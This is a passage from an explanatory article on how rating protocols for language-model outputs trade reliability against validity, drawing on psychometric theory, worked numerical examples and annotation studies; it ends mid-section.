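# Reliability and Validity Trade-offs in Human Annotation and Evaluation Protocols for Language Models

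## What reliability and validity mean for a rating protocol, and how they can conflict

Language models produce a lot of text that can't be marked against an answer key, such as advice, summaries, cover letters and explanations. Developers and researchers instead ask people to rate it, or prompt another language model to do so (a model judge). They use the ratings to compare models, train new ones and decide whether a model is ready for release. The rating instructions affect both how much the raters agree and what the ratings measure, and a change that improves agreement can make the ratings a worse measure of the text's quality. Most of the theory on this problem comes from educational and psychological testing, and much of it is decades older than language models.

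Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool sweater. The reply is polite and gives numbered steps, but one step is to soak the sweater in very hot water, which will shrink it. Five people rate the reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Four of them give it 5, 4, 4 and 4, and the fifth, the only one who has ruined a sweater before, gives it a 2.

Helpfulness is the *construct* here, the property that the evaluators want to measure but can't observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes the same point about the capabilities of language models, and adopts the social-science rule of distinguishing a construct from any measurement of it. The *protocol* is everything that determines how the ratings are produced: who the raters are, what instructions they get, what they see, what form their response takes, and how the evaluators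 combine five numbers into one. If the evaluators change any of these, they have a new protocol, even if the form is still labeled "helpfulness".

*Inter-rater agreement* is how far different raters give the same ratings to the same items. The four people who rated the sweater reply 4 or 5 agree well. *Reliability* is broader and has to be measured across more than one reply. If the five people rate two hundred replies, their ratings will vary from reply to reply. Reliability is the share of that variation that would recur with five other people, or with the same five next month. Agreement is one kind of evidence about reliability.

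*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading the ratings as measures of the construct for a stated use. This definition closely follows the testing standards of three American professional bodies in education and psychology, which Shepard (2016) describes as a consensus reached after a century of disagreement. The use has to be stated because the five ratings may be good at predicting which reply users will like but poor at predicting which reply will save the sweater. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats validity as a property of what scores mean rather than of the test itself. He uses "score" broadly enough to include ratings, and ratings of products as well as people, so his analysis extends fairly easily to the output of a language model.

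A measurement can be reliable without being valid. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, from Unofficial Google Data Science, gives the example of using a bathroom scale to find out how tall someone is. Averaging ten weighings gives a steadier number, but that number is still a weight, which tends to be higher for tall people but is not a measure of height.

### Leaving part of the construct out, and letting something else in

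Messick names two major threats to validity. *Construct underrepresentation* occurs when an assessment is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. *Construct-irrelevant variance* occurs when scores also vary with something outside the construct. If the instructions for the sweater question told raters to check that the reply addresses the question, gives clear steps and keeps a polite tone, the ratings would leave out accuracy, which is underrepresentation. If the raters also favored numbered lists regardless of their content, the ratings would partly reflect layout, which is irrelevant variance. One set of instructions can easily lead to both problems, and Messick holds that both threats operate in every assessment.

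Irrelevant variance can lower or raise a score. Messick gives the example of a test of subject knowledge that demands so much reading that poor readers get lower marks than their knowledge deserves. On a reading test, people who already know the passage can score higher than their reading ability deserves. The same errors occur in ratings of language models when a correct reply loses points for clumsy English or a wrong one gains points for sounding confident.

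In this definition, Messick describes irrelevant variance as "excess reliable variance". This variance can be reliable because raters can share the same bias. If all five raters like numbered lists, that preference makes them agree more, although people tend to think of error as something that differs between raters and makes them disagree.

People can also disagree about what a construct includes. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but which the American mathematics teachers' council counted as part of a broader construct called mathematical power. It is similarly debatable whether warmth is part of helpfulness. Warmth hardly matters to someone asking about a stained sweater, but it may matter a great deal to someone asking how to write to a bereaved friend. Statistics computed from the ratings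 can't settle whether warmth should count, because that depends on what the evaluators set out to measure.

### A three-part model of a rating

A small model makes the relation between reliability and validity exact. Let $X$ be the rating that one rater gives to one reply, measured from the average rating, and suppose that

$$X = C + B + E .$$

$C$ is the reply's standing on the construct. $B$ is *shared bias*, the effect of anything outside the construct that moves all raters under the protocol in the same way on this reply, such as a neat layout. $E$ is *rater noise*, which differs from rater to rater, for example because one rater is tired and another dislikes bullet points. We assume that the three parts are independent of one another, that noise is independent across raters, and that $X$ is scaled to have variance 1. The variances $c$, $b$ and $e$ of the three parts then sum to 1, so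 each is that part's share of the variance in the ratings.

If two raters rate the same large set of replies, their ratings share only $C$ and $B$, so the covariance between them is $c + b$. Each rater's ratings have variance 1, so $c + b$ is also the correlation between the two raters, which is the reliability of a single rater.

For validity, the model uses the correlation between the ratings and the construct. The covariance of $X$ with $C$ is just $c$, because the other two parts are independent of $C$. Dividing by the two standard deviations, 1 for the rating and $\sqrt{c}$ for the construct, gives

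$$\text{validity} = \frac{c}{1 \times \sqrt{c}} = \sqrt{c} .$$

Since $b$ cannot be negative, $c$ is at most $c + b$, and therefore

$$\text{validity} = \sqrt{c} \;\le\; \sqrt{c + b} = \sqrt{\text{reliability}} .$$

By the square-root bound, a rating with reliability 0.49 can correlate at most 0.70 with the construct, and it reaches 0.70 only when there is no shared bias. Reliability sets no minimum for validity, so a reliability of 1.00 is compatible with any validity from 0 to 1. For example, if $c$ is 0 and $b$ is 1, all raters agree exactly on every reply, but their ratings are unrelated to the construct.

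The algebra also shows why a reliability study cannot establish validity. Comparing raters with one another yields only the sum $c + b$, never $c$ and $b$ separately, however many raters and replies the study includes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives an example from benchmarks. A test with almost perfect internal consistency may be measuring how much of the test leaked into the models' training data.

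Shared bias in this sense has to vary from reply to reply. If all raters score every reply one point too high, the extra point has no variance, so it changes neither the reliability nor the correlation with the construct. It also doesn't affect how replies rank, but it can lead developers to release a model they should have held back if their rule is to release any model that averages above 4. This is another reason to tie validity to a use.

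The model also covers underrepresentation. Suppose helpfulness consists of two equal, independent parts, accuracy and fit to the question, and raters judge fit without noise but ignore accuracy. Their ratings are perfectly reliable, but their correlation with helpfulness is only $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. The model counts half of the variance in these ratings as construct and half as shared bias, even though the raters considered nothing irrelevant. Omitting part of the construct therefore lowers validity in the same way as including something irrelevant, and neither makes the raters disagree.

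#### The ceiling and the missing floor in practice

When two sets of measurements both contain noise, the highest correlation that can be expected between them is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Researchers use this ceiling to judge whether a low correlation reflects a weak relationship or noisy measurements. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares a questionnaire for language models with human ratings of how the models behave. The reliability of the human ratings, averaged for each model, ranged from 0.31 for deference and verbosity to 0.62 for guardedness, and the paper puts the ceiling between 0.55 and 0.78 depending on the trait. A correlation of 0.5 on deference, which would look mediocre by itself, would therefore be close to the highest that those ratings allow.

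Model judges can be consistent and still biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them, partly on MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers with human experts' preferences. In this format, called pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and says which is better. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly, with test-retest reliability above 0.95, but both also favoured answers based on their position. When every pair was shown in both orders, the share of verdicts that went to one position differed from the neutral 50% by 12.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. High reliability doesn't rule out this bias, since a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict each time it saw the same pair in the same order.

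There are two reasons to discount the finding somewhat. First, the judges ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so their high repeatability is unsurprising. Second, Norman and colleagues' figures don't fully support their remark that the most reproducible judges are among the least valid. On chance-corrected agreement with the human experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 14th of the 21 judges and Qwen 3 8B ranked 18th, while GPT-5.4-mini, which had hardly any position bias, ranked last. Position bias is one of several sources of invalidity, and apparently not the main one on that benchmark.

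A change of protocol can also move the variance caused by position bias from one part of the model to another. The position effect belongs to $B$ if every rater sees a given pair in the same order, but to $E$ if each rater gets a random order, because the effect then differs from rater to rater. AIMS Lab recommends random order because averaging then cancels the position effect along with other noise. The change makes a single rater look less reliable but makes the averaged score more valid.

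Whether reliability is evidence of validity depends on what the evaluators vary when they repeat the rating. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) provides unusually direct evidence because it includes an independent measure of how valid each rater's scores were. The raters were language models, given various prompt wordings and response formats, that scored people on the items of a depression questionnaire. Their scores were consistent across items, with a median Cronbach's alpha (a measure of that consistency) of 0.91, but across raters this consistency had a correlation of only 0.02 with validity. The study's explanation is that a model can form one overall impression of a person and apply it consistently to every item. Agreement across rewordings of the prompt did correlate with validity, at 0.71.

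The three-part model accounts for much of that pattern. Quirks of one wording are shared bias as long as everybody uses that wording, and they become visible as noise once the wording changes. A global impression that affects every item stays hidden however many items there are. The three-part model is less able to explain the study's finding that agreement between independent runs of the same rater also correlated with validity, at 0.76, since only chance differs between such runs. Within a single language model, item consistency also correlated with validity, with a median of 0.51. High reliability therefore doesn't guarantee validity, but some forms of it can be a clue.

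### A loose protocol and a strict one

The conflict comes out most clearly in numbers. The ones below are invented, and they obey the three-part model exactly.

Under the loose protocol, raters score how helpful the reply is from 1 to 5 and decide for themselves what counts as helpful. They differ a good deal in what they notice. The variance shares are 0.40 for the construct, 0.05 for shared bias and 0.55 for noise. Reliability is 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45, and validity is $\sqrt{0.40}$, or 0.63.

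The strict protocol replaces judgment with rules. Raters start from 5 and subtract a point if the reply has no numbered steps, another if it has fewer than 150 words, and so on. All raters can apply these rules in the same way, so noise falls to 0.15. But the rules only partly match helpfulness, and where they don't, all raters make the same error. Shared bias therefore rises to 0.35, which leaves 0.50 for the construct. Reliability is 0.85, and validity is $\sqrt{0.50}$, or 0.71.

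With one rater per reply, the strict protocol is more reliable and more valid. Its rules added a lot of bias but removed even more noise, and both contribute to the error in a single rating.

Most evaluations average several raters, though, and averaging treats the two unequally. The mean of $k$ independent noise terms has variance $e/k$. Construct and shared bias are the same for every rater, so averaging leaves them as they were. The validity of the average is

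$$\sqrt{\frac{c}{c + b + e/k}} .$$

The order already reverses with two raters, when the quantity under the root is $0.40 / (0.45 + 0.275) = 0.552$ for the loose protocol and $0.50 / (0.85 + 0.075) = 0.541$ for the strict one.

| Raters averaged | Validity, loose | Validity, strict | Reliability of the average, loose | Reliability of the average, strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
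| 2 | 0.743 | 0.735 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| No limit | 0.94 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two formulas give equal validity at about 1.9 raters, so the strict protocol is more valid only when a single person rates each reply. Going from one rater to five raises validity by more than 0.2 under the loose protocol and by less than 0.05 under the strict one. With unlimited raters, the noise averages out and validity depends only on the ratio of bias to construct, which is 0.05/0.40, or 0.125, under the loose protocol and 0.35/0.50, or 0.70, under the strict one. Someone choosing by reliability would pick the strict protocol for any finite number of raters.

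Averaging has the same effect on real ratings. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in language-model answers, five annotators rated a sample of 198 answers from 1 to 5 to check a model judge, with three ratings per answer. The judge's helpfulness scores correlated with the average human rating at only 0.42, but the judge still agreed with that average better than the annotators agreed with one another. The likely explanation, according to the study, is that averaging reduced the noise in individual ratings, while the comparison between annotators used two noisy ratings. If the annotators had shared a bias, averaging would not have removed it, and a judge with the same bias would have seemed more accurate as a result.

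The common saying that a measurement must be reliable to be valid applies to the score evaluators end up using, but not to the individual raters behind it. Under the loose protocol, a single rater's reliability is only 0.45, yet the average of ten raters correlates 0.89 with the construct.

The result in the example depends heavily on two features. The first is that the noise is independent. If half of the loose protocol's "noise" were a taste shared by the kind of people who sign up for rating work, adding more raters of that kind would not remove it, and the loose protocol's advantage would shrink or vanish. Using several model judges trained on similar data may create the same problem.

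The other is that the strict rules were bad. Instructions can also reduce noise by telling raters what to look for, such as by having them check every step of the reply against a reliable source on washing wool. Suppose a third protocol does this and ends up with shares of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. Its reliability is 0.85, the same as the strict protocol's, so a table of agreement statistics would not show any difference between the two, but its validity with a single rater is 0.89 instead of 0.71.

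### The attenuation paradox

In the 1940s, test theorists found a conflict between reliability and validity that did not involve bias. It concerned tests of many items, each marked right or wrong, with the number of right answers as the score. Gulliksen (1945) proved in *The Relation of Item Difficulty and Inter-Item Correlation to Test Variance and Reliability* that, under ordinary conditions, such a test becomes more reliable as its items become more correlated and more similar in difficulty. The most reliable test would have highly correlated items of equal difficulty, each passed by about half of the test-takers.

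Taken to its limit, the recipe produces a test whose items correlate perfectly, so anyone who passes one item passes them all, and the only possible scores are zero and full marks. In a passage quoted in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993), Gulliksen calls such a result undesirable "for obvious reasons" and admits that the test theory of the day gave no ground for rejecting it. Tucker (1946), in *Maximum Validity of a Test with Equivalent Items*, then calculated how closely scores correlate with what the test is supposed to measure. For a test of 100 interchangeable items, this correlation peaks while the items still correlate below 0.3 with one another, and falls as they correlate more strongly. Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954. She objected to basing a whole theory on reliability when validity does not rise steadily with it.

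High jumping illustrates the mechanism. Suppose a hundred bars are all set at 1.50 metres and each person jumps every bar once. If the jumpers are somewhat erratic, the number of bars cleared grades them well, with a weak jumper clearing ten, a middling one fifty and a good one ninety. If they are perfectly consistent, everyone who can jump 1.51 metres clears all hundred and everyone who can manage only 1.49 clears none. The count is then perfectly reliable, since it would be the same tomorrow, but it no longer separates a champion from a decent amateur. It graded the erratic jumpers more finely because their jumps varied from one bar to the next.

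*A Theory of Test Scores* (Lord, 1952) gives formulas from which the size of the effect can be calculated. The table shows the results for 100 interchangeable items, each of which half the test-takers pass, when ability is normally distributed.

| Correlation between items | Reliability of the test | Correlation of score with ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.894 |
| 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.964 |
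| 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.973 |
| 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.968 |
| 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.926 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.798 |

Reliability increases with each row of the table, while validity peaks near 0.97 and then falls. In every row, validity stays within its upper bound, the square root of reliability. It is just under that bound in the first two rows and 0.2 below it in the last.

Lord thought that people were making too much of this. He attributed the problem partly to the ordinary correlation coefficient, which measures how well a straight line fits. As items become more alike, the relation between ability and score bends into an S, so the straight line fits worse even though the scatter around the curve shrinks. Lord proved that the correlation measured along the curve from ability to score equals the square root of the reliability, so it does not fall as reliability rises. He also found that the gap between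 the two coefficients is negligible in practice for items of medium difficulty, unless the items correlate much more strongly than test items usually do. The gap could become noticeable for very easy or very hard items.

The curve does not fully solve the problem, because people who use a test infer ability from the score, not the score from ability. When there are only two scores, no curve can recover the differences among people who share one. In *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, his reply to Loevinger, Lord (1954) concedes that a curvilinear coefficient shrinks the region of paradox but does not eliminate it. His stronger point was that people often greatly overestimated the extent of the paradox in real achievement and aptitude testing. The table supports him, because its first two rows match hypothetical tests he used as illustrations, with reliabilities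 of 0.80 and 0.94, and reliability and validity are still rising together there.

Lord also objected to summarizing a test with a single validity coefficient, because it averages over people for whom the test works well and people for whom it hardly works. He preferred to ask how well a test discriminates for a specified decision about a specified person. By that standard, the hundred bars at 1.50 metres are an excellent test for anyone who only needs to know who can clear that height.

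Later work supports this. Linacre (1996), in *True-Score Reliability or Rasch Validity?*, simulated a 40-item test on groups with an ever wider spread of ability. Validity followed the square root of reliability over most of the range and dropped only where reliability was very high. In the figures above, a perfect split at the median still correlates 0.80 with ability, so his comment that a test of perfectly correlated items has almost no validity is too strong. Engelhard (1994), in *Resolving the attenuation paradox*, recommends items that discriminate about equally well and differ in difficulty, which amounts to setting the bars at different heights.

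A rating protocol can run into the paradox when it uses a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for scoring an output. If ten yes-or-no criteria all measure whether a reply is adequate, most replies will score 0 or 10, and evaluators cannot tell a good reply from an excellent one from the scores. Using some criteria that are harder to meet than others fixes this problem.

Lord's reassurance does not extend to shared bias. In the attenuation paradox, every item measures the right thing, and the test loses validity because its items have become redundant. Under the strict protocol for the sweater reply, the raters are partly measuring the wrong thing, namely length and layout. Shared bias can also reduce validity at any level of reliability, whereas the paradox arises only when reliability is very high. In the worked example, shared bias reduced validity at a reliability of 0.85, which many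 evaluators would consider good.

Plotting the scores reveals the paradox, because they pile up at the top and bottom of the scale. Ratings with a large shared bias can have an ordinary distribution, so finding the bias requires evidence from outside the ratings, such as the judgment of someone who knows about wool.

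## Stating what is to be measured and whether disagreement is part of it

Someone asks a chatbot how to do a three-day water fast. The reply describes what a healthy adult can expect and recommends rest and plenty of water, but it doesn't mention diabetes or eating disorders. Of five raters asked "Is this answer harmful?", three say no and two say yes. Whether that split is a fault in the ratings depends on what the evaluators meant by "harmful", and on whether they wanted the raters' own opinions or a verdict under some rule.

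### From a vague word to a construct

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend a procedure from the social sciences for making a vague concept measurable. Evaluators start with everything people might mean by the word and narrow it to an explicit definition, which must connect the concept to something observable. They choose raters, write guidelines and decide how to combine the ratings only after defining the concept.

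Their worked example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluators choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and a definition, such as text with dehumanizing or offensive associations. Because this definition still leaves much to interpretation, they look in sociolinguistics and social psychology for patterns that mark such text, like comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. They score each output by the total number of times these patterns appear in it.

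People can object to any of these steps. A colleague might notice that the list leaves out slurs. Disabled people might point out that calling them "inspirational" can be demeaning too. The addition is debatable because it gives a comparison to vermin the same weight as a comparison to furniture. None of these objections requires knowledge of annotation, and Wallach and colleagues want the definition settled separately partly so that outsiders can raise them. Evaluators who go straight to the guidelines make the same choices in a document few outsiders will read. Wallach and colleagues think this happened with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping. Both relied on crowdworkers and had only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group counts as one.

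For the fasting reply, the evaluators have to decide whose judgment counts. A doctor can estimate the medical risk, while someone who has had an eating disorder may know better how the reply reads to a vulnerable person, and expert and lay panels can disagree about the same text. The evaluators also have to say what decision the ratings will inform. If the ratings determine whether the chatbot refuses such questions, harm should be judged relative to refusing, since the person may fast anyway without any advice. If the ratings only determine where to add a warning, a much smaller risk is enough to justify one. Finally, the evaluators have to say which kinds of harm count, probably physical injury but perhaps also distress, offense or harm to third parties.

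The length of the passage that raters label can change the construct. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed a researcher who had labeled trial transcripts for gender stereotyping. Lawyers and witnesses often interrupt each other, and the team couldn't agree whether to label an interrupted exchange once or three times. Before labeling the final data, they chose longer passages because they expected better agreement. They gave up part of the construct for reliability, because they could no longer count how often a sexual remark about a woman was repeated. The researcher believed that hearing such a remark five times affects a listener more than hearing it once.

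### Mistakes, unclear instructions and differences of view

The two people who called the fasting reply harmful may have had different reasons. A rater may have skimmed the reply and missed the word "healthy", which is a mistake. A rater may instead have assumed that leaving out a warning counts as harm, which the instructions did not address. A rater could also have read everything carefully, understood the question as intended, and still believe that chatbots should never help people fast.

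Training or closer checking reduces raters' mistakes, and rewriting fixes unclear instructions, but neither will change a rater's considered view. Harvey and colleagues, who also reviewed 132 publications, add two other sources of disagreement. Sometimes the item lacks necessary information, such as whether the person asking has diabetes. Sometimes the rater is the wrong kind, for example when an AI system produces ratings that were meant to record human preferences. They write that annotation managers often treat all low agreement as error and refuse to pay the raters, even where disagreement is so widespread that the instructions or the data are more likely to be the cause.

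Disagreement is common in ratings of language models. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each model response, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the responses. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites Zhang and colleagues' analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets of human preferences between model outputs. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and error alone explained fewer than 25% of those cases.

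Evaluators can separate mistakes from stable views by asking the same people to rate the same items again, because people usually repeat a judgment they hold but are unlikely to repeat a mistake. Few evaluators do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported such a check. Evaluators can also look for stable views in existing ratings. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), researchers measured how each person's ratings of emotional scenarios differed from those of others who rated the same scenarios, then randomly split each person's scenarios into halves. The differences in one half correlated 0.66 with those in the other, and shuffling the raters' identities reduced the correlation to about zero. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found a similar regularity in a labeling case study, where certain pairs of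 annotators consistently agreed and others consistently disagreed.

These results rule out carelessness as the main explanation, but a rater who has misunderstood the instructions will also be consistent. Checking for that requires changing the instructions, or at least asking raters what they thought the question meant. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a trial on about 50 samples, after which the researchers revised the guidelines and collected five new ratings of each item. All five annotators chose different labels in only about 1% of cases, and the paper concludes that the remaining disagreement doesn't come from unclear guidelines. The trial was sensible, but the 1% figure is weak evidence for that conclusion. If there were five labels, annotators choosing at random would all differ less than 4% of the time. An unclear instruction is also more likely to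 split raters between two readings than to make all five choose different labels.

Harvey and colleagues suggest better instructions as a remedy for subjectivity as well as ambiguity. That is right if the evaluators want every rater to apply the same standard, but if they want to know what people think, such instructions would remove the differences of opinion they set out to measure.

### Surveying views or applying one standard

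Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) name these two aims in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. *Descriptive annotation* surveys raters' own beliefs, while *prescriptive annotation* has them apply one belief, spelled out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it.

In an experiment published in 2022, 60 people were randomly assigned to three groups of 20. Everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The groups differed only in the question and instructions they were given. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, measures agreement among several raters beyond what chance would produce, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

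| Group | Question | Further instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as prescriptive | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa is low despite 73.9% agreement because one label was much more common than the other. The published figures imply that raters in the descriptive group would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance.

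The control group shows that the detailed guidelines caused the rise in agreement. Its members saw the same impersonal question as the prescriptive group, but agreed with each other no more than the descriptive group, who reported their own feelings. The posts they disagreed about also didn't differ systematically from those the descriptive group disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that people given only a short definition tend to rely on their own views.

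The two groups answered different questions, so the prescriptive group's higher agreement doesn't show that it measured hatefulness better. The descriptive group reported how they felt, and twenty people who feel differently should give different answers. A kappa of 0.78 from that group would have been suspicious unless their feelings really were that similar. The prescriptive group reported what the guidelines implied about each post. Their agreement is good evidence that the guidelines were clear and that they followed them, but the experiment had no outside standard for checking whether the guidelines define hate speech well. In the three-part model, any flaw in that definition is shared bias. Two research groups with different guidelines could each report a kappa of 0.78 while labeling different posts as hateful.

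The three-part model also treats all differences between raters as noise, which suits prescriptive annotation but can mislead in a survey. Suppose all raters give one reply 3 out of 5 for helpfulness, while half give another reply 1 and half give it 5. Both replies average 3, but a developer would want to know that some users find the second very helpful and others find it unhelpful.

#### The case for each

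Prescriptive annotation suits an organization that has already decided how a system should behave. For example, a social media company that enforces a content policy needs labels that follow the policy. Disagreement is then useful for quality control, because it means either that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. A written standard also lets outsiders see and challenge the belief that the labels encode.

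The main drawback is that somebody has to choose that belief, and may leave out the people it affects most. Guidelines also can't cover every case, so raters still have to use personal judgment for the rest. Raters may not even consult the guidelines. In *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024), two annotators labeled sentences as subjective or objective using a list of twelve guidelines, and said they checked the list mainly for hard sentences. Another two, who never saw the labels, picked the guidelines that applied to each sentence, and the researchers converted their choices into labels. This pair's agreement on the resulting labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure), was 0.46 in one batch of 100 sentences and 0.58 in the other, but their agreement on which guidelines applied was only 0.29 and 0.39.

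Choosing among twelve guidelines is harder than choosing between two labels, so some drop in agreement was to be expected, and one pair of annotators is weak evidence. But people can clearly arrive at the same label by different rules, and ordinary agreement figures don't show this. Recording the guidelines also increases the time per batch from 60 minutes to about 150.

Descriptive annotation suits evaluators who need to know how users, or particular groups of users, will react. It can also reveal which items are contested. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which people disagreed strongly about how harmful sexually explicit language is, but people in every country rated support for mass murder as very harmful. They also cite a finding that raters who are not Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. An average over a mostly white panel would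 hide that pattern, and high agreement within the panel would make the average look trustworthy.

Descriptive annotation is a survey of opinion, so it needs many more raters, and they have to represent the people whose views the evaluators care about. If half of a population finds a reply harmful, a random sample of 20 gives a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points, and a sample of 100 still gives about 10. Röttger and colleagues mention one project that collected toxicity ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. Mistakes are also harder to spot, since any odd rating might be a sincere opinion. Low agreement no longer indicates poor quality, and reducing the ratings to a majority label discards the differences of opinion that the survey was meant to measure.

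*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) describes a shift in language-technology research from removing disagreement as noise to modeling it as information. That shift doesn't make descriptive annotation the better default. Röttger and colleagues consider neither descriptive nor prescriptive annotation superior, and mainly criticize datasets whose makers never chose between them. Their control group shows the problem. Its question mentions "criteria", so its labels seem to apply a standard, but they mostly record the opinions of 20 people who weren't selected to represent any larger group.

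### When more than one answer is reasonable

A single rater may also find more than one rating reasonable for the same item. For example, a careful rater might think the fasting reply is harmful if the person asking has diabetes and harmless if not, and find nothing in the instructions about which to assume. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It can arise because the item gives too little context or because a word such as "toxic" is too vague.

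Most protocols use *forced choice*, in which the rater must select one option. In a *response set*, the rater instead marks every option they consider reasonable. For a yes/no question, the response set can be only yes, only no, or both. Forced choice allows only two answers, so it cannot record that a rater finds both reasonable.

Suppose 100 people rate the fasting reply. On careful reflection, 20 would accept only "yes, harmful", 40 would accept only "no", and 40 would accept either. When forced to choose, 10 of the last group say yes and 30 say no, which makes the total 30 votes for yes and 70 for no. Standard practice would be to record the reply as harmless by a clear majority, even though 60 of the 100 consider "harmful" a reasonable answer.

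Guerdan and colleagues express this as a decomposition. Let $\theta^*$ be the shares of raters whose stable view is each response set, that is, the answers they would consistently accept if they did the task carefully. A matrix $E$ describes error, meaning how often someone with one stable view reports another. A matrix $F$ describes how raters get from the set they report to a single forced answer. The distribution of forced-choice answers is then

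$$o = F E\,\theta^* .$$

If nobody makes an error, $E$ drops out, and the example becomes

$$o = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.20 \\ 0.40 \\ 0.40 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.30 \\ 0.70 \end{pmatrix} .$$

If a tenth of those who would accept both answers overlook the case for "yes" and report only "no", the shares become 0.20 for only "yes", 0.44 for only "no" and 0.36 for both. The forced-choice result becomes 0.29 "yes" to 0.71 "no". Anyone who saw only that result could not tell that an error had occurred.

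The split between yes and no doesn't determine the sizes of the three groups. Describing the groups takes two numbers, since the third share follows from the others, but a forced choice yields only one. A population in which 30 people accept only yes, 70 accept only no and nobody accepts both would produce the same 30–70 split. The first population needs clearer instructions about who is asking, while people in the second actually disagree.

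This matters most when evaluators use human ratings to choose a model judge. For example, two judges might each rate the fasting reply many times, with a filter that blocks a reply if at least half of the ratings include "yes" as a reasonable answer.

| Rater | Only yes | Only no | Both | Forced choice, yes–no | Accepts "yes" | Filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 20% | 40% | 40% | 30–70 | 60% | Block |
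| Judge A | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60–40 | 60% | Block |
| Judge B | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30–70 | 30% | Allow |

Judge A's response sets match the human raters' exactly, but it always picks "yes" when both answers are acceptable. On forced choice, it therefore contradicts the human majority, while Judge B looks perfect. An evaluator following standard practice would choose Judge B and get a filter that lets the reply through.

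Real judges differ in this way. Guerdan and colleagues estimated how often a judge that picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. When judges rated the fluency of summaries, the estimates ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. One common way of comparing forced-choice ratings selected GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge for this task, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 0.28 to the error in that estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1.

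The published study covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Judges chosen by standard forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. An early version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), gave 34%, but that figure came from five models rating toxicity in one dataset. Both numbers describe a bad case rather than the usual loss.

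They also rest on assumptions about which answers people would have accepted. The existing datasets contained only forced-choice human ratings, so the researchers had to reconstruct the human response sets, using a range of assumptions taken from the judges' behavior. When they assumed that few people who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, comparing the full distribution of forced-choice answers worked nearly as well as their own method. The gap grew once that share reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Evaluators would have to ask people to find out how often they would accept both options on a given task.

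With only 100 pairs of ratings in both formats, the researchers could correct the remaining forced-choice data almost as well as if they had known the true relation between the two formats. Their correction assumes that all raters who are torn between two answers are equally likely to choose a given one, which may well be false if, say, doctors are more cautious than other raters. They prefer the simpler solution of adding an option such as "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Without this instruction, some raters will use "maybe" for mild harm and others will use it when they have not read the reply properly.

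Indeterminacy also complicates the retest described above. A rater who accepts both answers may say yes this month and no the next without making a mistake either time. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, a model judge giving two-way ratings scored 0.93 where all five people agreed, but only about 0.76 where the most common human label fell short of a majority. The paper treats human disagreement as a measure of how difficult an item is. Indeterminacy offers another reading, since some of the items without a majority label may have had no single right answer.

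### The construct statement

Before drafting any instructions, a designer should be able to write down what the ratings are for and what they will measure. For the chatbot that answered the fasting question, the statement might read:

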